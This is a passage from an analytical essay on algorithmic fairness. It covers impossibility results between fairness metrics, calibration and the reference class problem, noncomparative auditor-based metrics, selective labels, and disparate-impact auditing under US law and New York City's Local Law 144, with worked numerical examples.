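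We may not need their view of what sex is to criticise the Berkeley comparison. Someone who thinks that sex causes people to choose different departments can still regard that influence as unfair, and causal researchers sometimes count such an indirect path as discrimination. But their argument removes the presumption that a gap is fair once choice of department explains it.

### Replacing sex with its signals, or matching people

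According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Weinberger defends causal models by looking at signals of race and sex instead of race and sex themselves. For example, researchers can send employers CVs that differ only in whether the name is a man's or a woman's. They can change the name without imagining a world in which being a woman means something else.

Sending employers the same CV under different names is a good way to find out whether they react to a name. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object to how most researchers interpret such experiments, but an employer who rejects a CV under a woman's name and accepts it under a man's has treated the woman worse, whichever account of sex is right. The method can't settle whether a hiring tool is fair if the tool isn't given names and favours mathematics graduates.

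In *Reconciling algorithmic fairness criteria*, Beigang (2023) proposes comparing matched people, who are similar in every respect except the one that defines the groups. This could also ease the conflict between predictive parity and equalised odds. Suppose that in each of two groups of 100 people, 60% of those without steady work would reoffend and 10% of those with it would, and that a tool flags everyone without steady work. We then match 20 people without steady work and 20 with it from each group. If the matched people reoffend at the same rates, 12 of the 20 flagged people and 2 of the 20 unflagged people in each group would reoffend, so the tool would satisfy both criteria in the matched sample.

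| | All of A | All of B | Matched A | Matched B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without steady work | 80 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| With steady work | 20 | 80 | 20 | 20 |
| Would reoffend | 50 | 20 | 14 | 14 |
| Flags that are right | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Non-reoffenders flagged | 64% | 10% | 31% | 31% |
| Reoffenders missed | 4% | 40% | 14% | 14% |

Matching gives the groups the same base rate, so the impossibility result no longer prevents the metrics from agreeing. Real matches are rarely exact, so we expect the conflict between metrics to shrink rather than vanish. Honenberger, Ola and colleagues describe Beigang's claim in those terms in *Effects of Matching on Evaluation of Accuracy, Fairness, and Fairness Impossibility*.

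But the matched sample includes only eight of the 32 people in group A whom the tool wrongly flagged. Matching shows that the tool treats people in the same work situation alike. It doesn't show whether work was the right thing to match on, which is what Hu and Kohler-Hausmann dispute. If employers refuse to hire people from group A, being out of work may be part of the disadvantage we wanted to measure.

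Someone who accepts their account could draw two conclusions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes. The strong one is that defining groups by a label in the data misrepresents race and sex, so parity on a metric that does this shows nothing about fairness between real groups. The modest one is that such a metric depends on a contested view of race and sex, which its users should state and defend.

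The strong conclusion is hard to accept. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann themselves note that more people labelled male than female apply to study mathematics, so we can evidently learn something about the social category from a count by label. The modest conclusion is easier to defend and still has practical consequences. A university could report its admissions gap both with and without an adjustment for department, and explain why it thinks the adjustment is fair.

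### Equal risk and unequal histories

Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach argue that likeness must take account of structural injustice, meaning institutions and social practices that systematically disadvantage some groups. They imagine an accurate mortgage system that treats applicants with the same risk of default alike. One applicant is a single mother whose career has gaps because she couldn't find affordable childcare. Another has the same risk but hasn't faced any such disadvantage. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach think the system shouldn't treat these two applicants as equivalent.

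Removing race and sex from the data wouldn't help, since other data also reflect past injustice. American lenders once refused loans in many Black neighbourhoods, a practice known as redlining. Those neighbourhoods now tend to be hotter because they have more pavement and fewer trees, so a model could pick up the effects of redlining from weather data. Removing race would also make it harder for a lender to measure how much those effects influence its decisions.

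Adding up separate disadvantages doesn't solve the problem either. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach borrow an example from the philosopher Jenkins, who supposes that women are less likely than men to have paid work, and that Black people are less likely to have it than white people. Even then, Black women could be more likely to have paid work than either white women or Black men, if they are under more pressure to earn money and employers prefer them for domestic jobs. They could still face disadvantages of their own when they apply for loans.

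It isn't obvious what the mortgage lender should do with such information. If both applicants have a 20% chance of default, the lender can expect to lose the same amount on equal loans to each, whatever caused the risk. The mother's history may be a good reason for someone to bear that cost, but we would still have to decide whether that should be the lender, its other customers or the government. Approving the loan may also harm her if she can't keep up the payments.

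Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach ask the lender's staff not to decide how to treat the applicant based on the score alone, and to find out more about her situation before they act. They don't say that the lender must approve the loan. They also leave open which theory of justice should guide the decision, which is understandable, but the hardest part of judging likeness then remains.

### Does the impossibility result lose its grip?

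In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, Ben Green (2022) argues that the choice between metrics looks so hard because researchers study one decision in isolation. He calls this approach formal algorithmic fairness and contrasts it with a substantive approach, in which researchers examine the social hierarchies behind a decision and what happens to people afterwards.

Green uses a hypothetical perfect risk tool, which would satisfy both predictive parity and equalised odds, to show the limits of the formal approach. Black defendants in the COMPAS data reoffended more often than white defendants, so a court that detained everyone the tool flagged would still jail a larger share of Black defendants. Green attributes the difference in reoffending to past and present discrimination, so he thinks the court would be punishing Black communities for conditions that others had imposed on them.

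Green recommends two kinds of reform. His relational response would reduce the differences between groups before anyone reaches court, for example through better access to education, welfare and housing. His structural response would make a high risk score less harmful, for example by having courts detain fewer people or offer support to those at high risk. Green cites evidence that several places stopped seeking pretrial detention for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies without a rise in reoffending.

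The relational response reduces the conflict between metrics, though removing the conflict entirely may take a long time. In the original two-group example, cutting group A's base rate from 50% to 30% would lower its false positive rate from 20% to about 8.6%, if the tool's predictive value and false negative rate stayed the same. That is much closer to group B's 5%, but still higher.

The structural response changes the consequences of being flagged without changing the arithmetic. A gap in false positive rates matters less if a flag brings a text-message reminder instead of a night in jail. But if a flag brings valuable help, people will care about who misses out. Group B could complain if the tool overlooked more of its members who needed support, and the people running a programme with too few places would again have to choose between metrics.

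Green's argument is convincing as advice about where to look for reforms, but the word "escaping" in his title is an overstatement. He accepts that no tool can satisfy every mathematical definition of fairness when it informs decisions about individuals in an unequal society. A judge deciding about a defendant today can't wait for better schools, though a legislature can change what the judge is allowed to do.

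Changing the mathematical conditions may also reduce the conflict. Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, propose a condition called Spanning, which is weaker than calibration and compatible with equalised odds outside trivial cases. So the conflict depends partly on how strict a condition we require scores to meet.

### People, coins and rooms

The philosopher Brian Hedden thinks that most of the conflicting metrics are not requirements of fairness. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), he tests 11 of them on an artificial case. Each person gets a random coin, labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and is then randomly assigned to one of two rooms. An algorithm uses the labelled chance as the person's score and predicts heads if it is above 50%.

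In room A, 12 people have coins with a 75% chance of heads and eight have coins with a 12.5% chance. In room B, ten people have 60% coins and ten have 40% coins. If the coins land exactly as often as their labels imply, the results are:

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Heads (base rate) | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Predicted heads | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Predictions of heads that are right | 75% | 60% |
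| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |

Hedden thinks this algorithm is perfectly fair because it ignores which room people are in and uses the best evidence there is. Yet it violates every metric on his list except strict calibration within groups, even though the base rates are equal. It makes more mistakes in room B because the coins there have closer to a 50% chance of landing heads, which makes their flips harder to predict.

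The example is also relevant to Green's relational response. Equal base rates make it possible for an imperfect tool to satisfy the conflicting metrics, but they don't guarantee that it will. Two groups could reoffend at the same rate and still have different error rates if one contained more people whose behaviour was hard to predict.

If Hedden is right about the coins, a gap in error rates doesn't by itself make an algorithm unfair, though he allows that it may be evidence of unfairness. He also admits that rooms differ from races, since nobody has suffered historical oppression for being in room A, and being there doesn't affect how a coin lands. But one fair algorithm that violates a metric is enough to refute the claim that the metric is always necessary for fairness.

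But someone could accept Hedden's verdict on the rooms and still think that equal error rates are necessary between groups with a history of injustice. Hertweck and three colleagues argue that morally distinct types of prediction need different fairness constraints, in a reply summarised in *People are not coins* (Hertweck 2023). Hedden's example wouldn't refute a requirement that applied only to some types of prediction.

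Hedden and Green disagree more about what to call unfair than about what to do. Hedden thinks an algorithm may be fair even when its use has unjust results. In such cases, he thinks the remedy may be to change society or how people use the predictions, through measures such as reparations, criminal justice reform and different cut-offs for different groups.

### What does Emily's score mean?

Hedden defends calibration because without it, the same score would be evidence of different levels of risk in different groups. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* argues that fairness doesn't require calibration, since we don't think a lack of calibration entails unfair bias in ordinary hiring. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, argues that calibration can't do what its defenders claim anyway.

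Hu gives the example of Emily, a white woman of 20 with a risk score of 8 out of 10. Among people with that score, the share who have the outcome depends on which group we look at:

| People with a score of 8 | Share with the outcome |
|---|---|
| White people | 80% |
| People aged 20 | 80% |
| Women | 67.5% |
| White women aged 20 | 70% |

The tool is calibrated by race and by age, since the figures for Black people and for 35-year-olds are also 80%. It isn't calibrated by sex, because the figure for men is 92.5%. So Emily's score means the same as a Black man's if we group them by race, but not if we group them by sex. This is the reference class problem again. Hu thinks researchers overlook it because the people in their examples often have only one or two attributes, such as being in room A.

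We could avoid the problem if we knew the right group for each person. But Hu points out that we could then look up the person's risk directly and wouldn't need calibration to interpret the score.

She proves that only a perfect predictor can be calibrated for every group. If a predictor is imperfect, we can put the people it got wrong into a group of their own, where its scores will be badly off. However, nobody can identify that group until the outcomes are known, and Hedden defines calibration by expected results. In his example, the scores are calibrated in that sense for any group we choose before the coins land, although the algorithm can't predict every toss. But courts and banks don't know people's true risk, so his definition doesn't solve Emily's problem for them.

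A defender of calibration might require it only for groups that matter socially, such as races. The philosopher Benjamin Eva thinks we should choose significant groups this way, though he doesn't think calibration is necessary even for them. He imagines a tool that gives drivers with good credit a 5% risk of an accident and drivers with bad credit a 10% risk. The true risks are 2.5% and 5% for older drivers, and 3.75% for young drivers whatever their credit. If the four combinations of age and credit are equally common, young and old drivers have the same average score and the same average risk, and Eva considers the tool fair to both.

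Hu doubts this. A young driver with bad credit gets twice the score of one with good credit, although credit makes no difference to how safely young drivers drive. Telling the driver with bad credit that the errors balance out across his age group won't answer his complaint.

Computer scientists can calibrate a score for many overlapping groups at once, which they call multicalibration. Hu grants that this may make predictions more accurate, but some groups will still be left out. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025) argues, more optimistically, that making predictions about many people at once helps reduce the problem, and that statistical tools can do this efficiently, although they can't determine one individual's probability. A court may therefore be able to improve its scores considerably without being able to tell Emily which figure is really hers.

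### Better comparisons, not fewer

Even a perfect measure of likeness wouldn't tell a court how harshly to treat anyone, so it wouldn't help the jaywalkers in Kiviat's example.

But the two critiques can start from the same facts. The single mother who applies for a mortgage could say that the lender should treat her better than an applicant who has the same risk but has never faced her disadvantages. She could also say that the lender shouldn't hold her lack of childcare against her, regardless of who else applies. The lender could answer the first complaint, which is comparative, by offering the other applicant worse terms, but that wouldn't address the second, which is noncomparative.

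Green's proposals also draw on both kinds of justice. He wants to reduce pretrial detention partly because it deepens racial inequality, and he cites critics who think jailing people for crimes they might commit violates their rights.

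## Can fairness be measured without comparing people?

Turning the single mother's noncomparative complaint into a metric would require measuring how far the mortgage lender's decision was from the one it owed her. Some computer scientists have proposed metrics of this kind, while others argue that such metrics don't measure fairness.

### Fairness as comparison by definition

Ben-David and colleagues build comparison into their definition. They treat a fairness notion as a test that takes a decision rule and the people it applies to, and returns either "fair" or "unfair". The test must meet two conditions. First, if everyone in the data has the same recorded features, it must return "fair" for every rule. Second, if two rules make the same decisions about everyone in the data, it must return the same result for both, however differently they would treat people outside the data.

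The first condition excludes accuracy as a measure of fairness. Suppose a university rejects all its applicants, who have identical records and would all have done well. A test based on mistakes would classify the rejections as unfair, but they are fair under the definition.

A rejected applicant who later graduated with distinction can show unfairness only by pointing to someone like a friend who got in with lower grades. Ben-David and colleagues would call these two people an evidence set, a small group whose treatment proves the admission rule unfair no matter who else is in the data. Two people are enough to show a violation of individual fairness, or of the requirement that a less qualified applicant must not do better than a more qualified one.

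Group metrics have no evidence sets. Suppose a bank approves 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. If 20 more women apply and the bank approves them all, it has approved 60 of 120 women, and demographic parity holds. Nothing has changed for the 60 women it refused, so none of them could have used the original gap to prove that her own refusal was unfair. Ben-David and colleagues think members of marginalised groups often face this problem. Other people may accept that the group is disadvantaged, but each member still has to show that a particular decision was unfair.

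Ben-David and colleagues also want a test to identify who was mistreated. Under Dwork and colleagues' version of individual fairness, giving two similar people different decisions is a violation, but neither person counts as the victim. Identifying the victims doesn't determine the remedy, though. If 100 nearly identical people apply to a university and it accepts one, the other 99 each have a complaint, yet the smallest change that would make the rule fair is to reject the accepted applicant too. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that this makes one person worse off and helps nobody.

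Ben-David and colleagues' formal conditions are weaker than the view behind them. For example, a test could meet both conditions by returning "unfair" whenever there are at least two kinds of applicant and the university has wrongly rejected somebody. Its evidence sets would contain two people, but the second could be anyone, because the result wouldn't depend on how the university treated that person. So the conditions prevent a test from returning "unfair" when there is only one kind of person, but they don't guarantee that the test involves comparing people when there are two. They present the definition only as a necessary condition, so someone who shares their view could add a stricter one.

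### Comparing each decision with an auditor's

Mukund Telukunta and Venkata Sriram Siddhardh Nadendla, computer scientists at Missouri University of Science and Technology, take the opposite approach. In *On the Identification of Fair Auditors to Evaluate Recommender Systems* and *Non-Comparative Fairness for Human-Auditing and Its Relation to Traditional Fairness Notions*, they compare a system's decision about a person with the decision that an expert auditor considers right for that person. Let f(x) be the system's decision about person x and g(x) the auditor's. (They use the letters the other way round.) The system is ε-noncomparatively fair if, for every x,

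|f(x) − g(x)| < ε

They allow other ways of measuring the distance between two decisions, as long as the same one applies throughout.

An Apple Card user accused Apple of gender bias because his credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although their profiles were similar. Telukunta and Nadendla discuss this complaint and imagine an auditor who thinks that anyone who has a high enough credit score and pays on time should get a limit of $3,000, and everyone else $1,000. This auditor could judge the wife's limit without knowing her husband's.

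Their main theorem connects the two kinds of fairness. Suppose the auditor satisfies individual fairness, so that |g(x) − g(x′)| ≤ L · d(x, x′) for every pair of people, and the system is within ε of the auditor for everyone. Then, for every pair,

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · d(x, x′) + 2ε

The proof bounds the distance between two people's decisions, f(x) and f(x′), by way of g(x) and g(x′). The distance from f(x) to g(x) is at most ε, from g(x) to g(x′) at most L · d(x, x′), and from g(x′) to f(x′) at most ε. The distance from f(x) to f(x′) is therefore at most their sum, 2ε + L · d(x, x′).

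For example, let L = 1 and suppose Ann and Bob are 0.1 apart. The auditor would give Ann a 60% chance of a loan and Bob a 70% chance. A bank that stays within five points of the auditor might give Ann 55% and Bob 75%. The gap between them has doubled from 10 points to 20, the most the theorem allows. Even two almost identical applicants could be ten points apart.

Telukunta and Nadendla state the theorem with fixed thresholds. Two people count as similar if the distance between them is at most κ, and a rule is (κ, δ)-individually fair if its treatment of similar people never differs by more than δ. If the auditor is (κ, δ)-individually fair and the system is within ε of the auditor, the system is (κ, δ + 2ε)-individually fair. This resembles Levine and Pannier's claim that noncomparative justice entails comparative justice, except that it allows for some error.

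The theorem is useful only if the auditor treats similar people similarly, and rules with cut-offs don't. The imaginary Apple Card auditor gives people $2,000 more if they reach the required credit score, so if someone one point short counts as similar to someone who just reaches it, δ must be at least $2,000.

The theorem also adds nothing for yes-or-no decisions. If f and g can only be 0 or 1, the system's decision about a person either matches the auditor's or differs from it by 1. A system that matches on everyone is identical to the auditor's rule. If it differs on even one person, ε has to be more than 1, and the theorem's limit on the gap between two people is then more than 2, although that gap can never exceed 1. Telukunta and Nadendla noticed this and tested individual fairness on COMPAS's ten-point scores instead.

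They prove similar results for demographic parity, equal opportunity and predictive parity, which they call calibration. If the auditor's gap between groups is at most δ, the system's gap is at most δ + 2Mε, where M limits how much a group's rate can change when the decisions about its members change slightly.

The size of M depends on how the system turns scores into decisions. If a bank decides by lottery and f(x) is each person's chance of a loan, changing everyone's chance by up to five points changes a group's approval rate by up to five points, so M is 1. With a cut-off, M can be very large. Suppose the bank approves everyone who scores above 50%, and it gives everyone in group B 51% where the auditor would give them 49%. The scores differ by only two points, but group B's approval rate is 100% under the bank's scores and zero under the auditor's. M would have to be about 50, and the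 theorem would then allow a gap of any size.

### When the auditor is biased

A system that stays close to a biased auditor will be biased too. Telukunta and Nadendla prove that if an auditor's treatment of two similar people differs by more than δ, the treatment they get from any system within ε of the auditor must differ by more than δ − 2ε. Suppose the auditor would give a man a 70% chance of a loan and an equally qualified woman 40%. A bank that stays within five percentage points of the auditor must leave a gap of at least 20 points, yet it still counts as noncomparatively fair.

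This result is not a converse of the main theorem, though they describe it as one. A converse would show that a system that treats similar people similarly must be close to a fair auditor. Their 2020 paper includes a claim like this, but the proof assumes that the distance between the system's decision and the auditor's has no upper limit, which is impossible for probabilities. The 2021 paper leaves the proof out. A bank that refuses everyone is a counterexample to the claim, since it treats all applicants alike even if a fair auditor would approve most of them.

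Telukunta and Nadendla suggest finding fair auditors by comparing them with a benchmark, such as a trained expert or a system that researchers have already studied. Suppose the benchmark's scores for similar people never differ by more than 10 points, and we tolerate a difference of up to 20. An auditor whose scores are always within five points of the benchmark's is then acceptable, because 10 + 2 × 5 = 20.

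But researchers would have checked the benchmark itself with comparative metrics, so the method can identify an auditor who favours men but not one who is equally wrong about everybody. For example, a benchmark that doubled every deserved sentence could pass those checks, and an auditor who agreed with it would then pass too.

The experiments don't resolve this worry, because they involved no human auditors. Telukunta and Nadendla wrote the auditors' rules themselves. For data on American incomes, their rule was to expect anyone with at least a bachelor's degree to earn more than $50,000. Telukunta and Nadendla chose to use auditors' own judgements partly because people disagree about comparative metrics even after training in them, but people may disagree just as much about what each applicant should get.

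### Fair predictions and just decisions

Other researchers combine comparative and noncomparative measures by applying them to different parts of a system. Kuppler, Kern and colleagues (2022), in *From fair predictions to just decisions?*, use "fair" for predictions and "just" for the rule that turns predictions into decisions. A bank that lends to the people most likely to repay may be following a just rule, but its predictions are unfair if its model underestimates how often women repay.

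Kuppler and colleagues give the example of a university department that predicts researchers' future h-index, a measure of how often other people cite their work. The department could interview the 10% of job applicants with the highest predictions because they deserve it most, or offer career support to the 10% of its staff with the lowest predictions because they need it most. A high prediction would put a researcher at the top of the first list and the bottom of the second, so the department can't decide who should get what from good predictions alone. Kuppler and colleagues consider desert, need, equality and efficiency as possible grounds for a decision and don't recommend one for every case. They think an institution should be able to defend its choice to everyone affected.

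Kuppler and colleagues propose a condition for predictions called error fairness, which holds when a model's errors have no systematic relationship to any of a person's features, including unrecorded ones. Most group metrics wouldn't detect that a tool makes larger errors about left-handed people, because handedness isn't a protected attribute. They object that any group about which the tool is systematically wrong has a reasonable complaint, because a jobseeker who wants a place on a public support programme can't go to a different agency.

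One proposed test for error fairness is to run the model on new people, record its errors, and use a regression to predict those errors from people's features. The metric is R², the share of the variation in the errors that the features explain, and the best score is zero.

This metric covers many more traits than the usual metrics do, but it is still comparative. A tool that overstated every defendant's risk by 20 percentage points would get a perfect score of zero, because everyone's error would be the same and the features would have no differences to explain. Kuppler and colleagues also want predictions to be as accurate as possible, which would rule this tool out, but R² doesn't measure accuracy.

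Strict error fairness is also hard to achieve when the outcome is yes or no, because the size of the errors depends on people's features even when every score equals the person's true risk. A score of 10% for someone with a true risk of 10% is 10 points too high if he doesn't reoffend and 90 points too low if he does. At a true risk of 50%, a score of 50% is off by 50 points either way. R² doesn't detect this dependence because the errors in each direction cancel out on average. Kuppler and colleagues acknowledge that perfect error fairness may be impossible, and they treat it as a goal to work towards.

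### How departures from justice are spread

Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024), in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, propose two metrics that assume we have chosen an ideal distribution, such as one in which everyone gets what they deserve or everyone has enough. A justice metric measures how far individuals are from this ideal. Since no real system reaches it, a fairness metric then measures whether the departures affect some groups more than others. Hertweck et al. argue that existing group metrics measure only these differences between groups.

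One of their examples is a teacher whose students all deserve a B. He gives a C to everyone in a small group and a B to everyone else. The grades as a whole may look close to the ideal because there are so few Cs, but all the students he has wronged are in that small group.

A similar example with prison sentences shows why both metrics are necessary. Suppose 90 offenders in group A and 10 in group B all deserve two years.

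| Court | Sentences in A | Sentences in B | Average departure from desert | Gap between group averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every sentence | 4 years | 4 years | 2 years | 0 |
| Harsher to group B | 2 years | 3 years | 0.1 years | 1 year |
| Tosses a coin | 1 or 3 years | 1 or 3 years | 1 year | about 0 |

The court that was harsher to group B would look best to an inspector who checked only the average departure. If the inspector checked only the gap instead, the court that doubled sentences would look the same as the one that tossed a coin.

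The justice metric, which measures the distance between an individual and an ideal, is noncomparative only if the ideal is noncomparative. If the ideal is that everyone gets the same, that distance depends on what other people have.

Hertweck and colleagues also warn against applying an ideal for individuals to group averages. Suppose everyone in a group of 100 needs five units of food to survive, but 95 people get four units each and the other five get 40 each. The average is 5.8 units, which is more than enough, but 95 people starve. The right number to report is the share of people who have at least five units.

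### Minimum standards as metrics

Counting the people who have enough is a noncomparative measure, and it can be turned into a requirement for groups without demanding equality between them. Mittelstadt and colleagues proposed minimum rates, such as detecting 80% of cancers in every group. Hertweck and colleagues combine this idea with a threshold for individuals. For every group a,

P(benefit ≥ t | group a) ≥ s

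The threshold t is what each person should have, and s is the share of each group that must have it. If t is five units of food and s is 80%, the test is met when 95% of one group and 82% of the other get enough. Hertweck and colleagues leave open whether the 13-point gap is unjust. Anyone who thinks it is can also require equal shares, but that risks levelling down, which means closing the gap by making the better-off group worse off.

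If everyone has a claim to five units of food, those who go hungry still have a complaint when 82% of their group is fed. So s, the share of a group that must receive enough, is not part of what people are owed. An institution may set s below 100% because it can't avoid every failure, but it should then report how many people it failed.

*Measuring the right thing* (2025) derives a metric from the work of the philosopher John Rawls, who held that economic inequalities should benefit the least advantaged. The metric counts an algorithm as fairer the higher the marginalised group's absolute level of welfare, and does not require equality. But we still need to compare groups to find out which is worst off, and to compare the algorithm with its alternatives to see whether that group could do better. Hertweck and colleagues object to metrics based on the worst-off group's average, because the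 poorest people may belong to a group that does well on the whole. They suggest looking at the worst-off 5% of individuals instead.

### Desert is not in the data

A noncomparative metric based on what each applicant deserves requires data on what a bank should have decided, which the bank doesn't record when it logs its decisions and whether borrowers repaid.

Organisations often use something they can count in place of the quality they care about. Kuppler and colleagues imagine a panel that wants to grant probation to the people who most deserve it. The panel treats past reoffending as a sign of how deserving someone is, but it has records only of arrests. Black people in the United States are more likely than white people to be arrested for the same amount of offending, so they will seem less deserving than they are.

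In *Identifying the desert decision rule to assess and achieve fairness*, Zhang, Ying and Miao (2026) treat the deserved decision as a hidden variable and try to estimate it. They measure unfairness as the probability that the actual decision differs from the deserved one. One of their examples is an experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan, who answered job advertisements with fictitious CVs under Black-sounding and white-sounding names.

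Suppose an experiment like this produced the following callback rates, with the same number of CVs in each cell:

| | Weaker CV | Stronger CV |
|---|---|---|
| Black-sounding name | 12% | 30% |
| White-sounding name | 28% | 55% |

Three main assumptions make it possible to work out how many applicants deserved a callback. First, applicants with the same qualifications deserve the same treatment whatever their race. Second, employers never call back a Black applicant who doesn't deserve it, and never reject a white applicant who does. Third, a stronger CV makes an applicant more likely to deserve a callback but doesn't change how often employers discriminate, so they reject the same share of deserving Black applicants, and call back the same share of undeserving white ones, whether the CVs are strong or weak.

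Black applicants with stronger CVs got 2.5 times as many callbacks as those with weaker ones. Discrimination removed the same share of deserved callbacks from both groups, so applicants with stronger CVs must deserve a callback 2.5 times as often. Employers rejected 45% of white applicants with stronger CVs and 72% of those with weaker ones. Favouritism removed the same share of deserved rejections from both groups, so applicants with stronger CVs must deserve rejection 45/72, or 0.625, times as often. Both ratios hold only if 20% of applicants with weaker CVs and 50% of those with stronger ones deserve a callback.

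Employers wrongly rejected 8% of Black applicants with weaker CVs and 20% of those with stronger ones. They wrongly called back 8% of white applicants with weaker CVs and 5% of those with stronger ones. Overall, about 10% of decisions differed from what the applicant deserved.

This is ingenious, but the estimate of desert depends on comparing Black and white applicants. If employers also rejected half of all deserving applicants for an arbitrary reason unrelated to race, the method would count those rejections as deserved. The second assumption would be false, since some white applicants would not get callbacks they deserved, but this might not be visible in the figures. The method therefore recovers the decision employers would have made without racial bias, which may still be unjust. Zhang and colleagues point out that tossing a coin would satisfy the first assumption without giving anyone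 what they deserve. They also say that data can contradict their assumptions but never confirm them.

Data can show what people deserve only when combined with assumptions about what they deserve. This is less of a problem for a benefits office, which can check its payments against the eligibility rules, than for an employer deciding which applicants deserve an interview.

### The loan nobody sees repaid

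Another objection is that many outcomes are missing, which researchers call the selective labels problem. If a bank refuses someone a loan, nobody finds out whether she would have repaid it, so it seems impossible to tell whether the refusal was a mistake.

*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that the selective labels problem affects comparative metrics too. Suppose 100 people in each of two groups would repay a loan, and the bank approves 90 of them in group A and 50 in group B. The bank fails equal opportunity because its approval rates for good borrowers differ by 40 percentage points. But it only learns who repays among the people it approved. It therefore approved all the good borrowers it knows about in both groups, and the gap appears to be zero. This happens to any lender that measures equal opportunity using only the people it approved.

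The missing outcomes also make accuracy uncertain. Suppose a bank approves 600 of 1,000 applicants, and 540 of them repay. It was right about those 540, but it might have been right or wrong about any of the 400 it refused, so between 54% and 94% of its decisions were correct. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) develops methods for handling this kind of uncertainty. It warns that figures based only on observed outcomes may overstate accuracy where it matters most, such as for people who were denied bail but wouldn't have reoffended. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites studies in which tests on approved borrowers misrepresented how accurate and fair credit models were for all applicants.

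A bank can use a model to estimate whether refused applicants would have repaid, but errors in those estimates can create or hide a gap between groups. Suppose the model underestimates repayment among refused applicants by ten percentage points in both groups, and the bank refuses a fifth of group A and half of group B. Its estimate of the share of all applicants who would repay is then two points too low for group A and five points too low for group B, so the estimated gap between the groups is wrong by three points.

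It helps if the bank lends to some people it would normally refuse and sees whether they repay. Valdrighi and colleagues designed an algorithm that encourages this exploration. In partly simulated data, it did about as well as one given every outcome. A bank can afford a few bad loans, but a court would find it harder to justify releasing defendants as an experiment.

Expert judgement can also fill some of the gaps. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) is about predicting recovery in neurological patients, where treatment decisions determine whose recovery doctors observe. It uses ordinary metrics for patients whose outcomes are certain and, for the rest, experts' guesses about what would have happened. These experts have much the same role as Telukunta and Nadendla's auditor, and their mistakes would affect the results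 in the same way.

Demographic parity avoids the problem because it doesn't use outcomes. The same is true of some noncomparative standards, such as a rule that a housing agency must help anyone whose income is below a certain level.

### Accuracy under another name

Ben-David and colleagues would say that a metric that judges each decision on its own measures accuracy, not fairness. This is partly true. If the auditor's standard g(x) is what each person went on to do, Telukunta and Nadendla's definition becomes a demanding form of accuracy. It requires the system to be close to the truth about everyone, whereas accuracy is usually averaged across people. A tool that was right about 99 people in 100 and badly wrong about the other one would have high average accuracy but fail the definition.

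Zhang and colleagues see the resemblance as an advantage. If the target is the decision a person deserves, predicting it more accurately also makes the system fairer, so a designer no longer has to give up one for the other. They think the usual trade-off arises because researchers try to predict past decisions that were unfair.

Whether a noncomparative metric measures anything beyond accuracy therefore depends on where its standard comes from. The auditor who expected graduates to earn more than $50,000 was only predicting incomes, so a metric based on that standard measures only accuracy. An auditor who thinks jaywalking warrants a small fine is judging what people deserve, and would object to every ten-year sentence in Kiviat's example, however accurately the police identified the jaywalkers.

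## What do laws and audits check, and what do they leave out?

An auditor who judges what people deserve needs a standard. Some laws set one, for example by forbidding lenders to use certain data. But the doctrine that has shaped most American audits of decision systems starts by comparing groups.

| Rule | What it checks | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US disparate-impact law on hiring | Gaps between groups, then whether the employer can justify them | Still in the statute, but federal agencies are abandoning it |
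| New York City's Local Law 144 | Gaps between groups | In force, weakly enforced |
| US rule against medical debt in credit reports | Which data lenders may use | Struck down in July 2025 |
| US rule on reasons for refusing credit | Explanation | In force |
| EU data-protection rule on automated decisions | Human review and explanation | In force |
| EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems | Accuracy, oversight and explanation | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |

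### How to compute an impact ratio

A hiring practice has a disparate impact if it excludes more of one group than another, even if it applies to everyone and nobody meant to discriminate. JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026) traces the disparate impact doctrine to the Supreme Court's 1971 decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* Duke Power required a high school diploma and certain test scores for its better jobs. These requirements kept out far more Black applicants than white ones, and the company couldn't show that either had much to do with the work. Congress wrote the doctrine into employment law in 1991.

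In 1978 four federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which include a quick test called the four-fifths rule. Regulators will generally suspect a practice if one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's:

impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ highest selection rate of any group

Suppose a hiring tool produces these results:

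| | Applied | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White applicants | 400 | 200 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Asian applicants | 100 | 48 | 48% | 0.96 |
| Black applicants | 200 | 90 | 45% | 0.90 |
| Race not given | 100 | 20 | 20% | Not calculated |

The tool passes because every ratio is above 0.8. But the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, has called this threshold "merely a rule of thumb", as Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) note in *Auditing the Audits*. One weakness is that the result depends on whether we count acceptances or rejections. A tool that accepts 96% of white applicants and 80% of Black applicants has a ratio of 0.83, although it rejects Black applicants five times as often.

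### What New York City's audits found

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated hiring and promotion tools to have an independent auditor calculate impact ratios every year and to post a summary on their websites. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply, though it might be liable under other laws.

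Many tools give scores instead of a yes or a no. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This comparison may have little to do with how the employer uses the scores. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply, and 50 in each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and 16 are from group A and 4 from group B, the ratio for interviews is 0.25.

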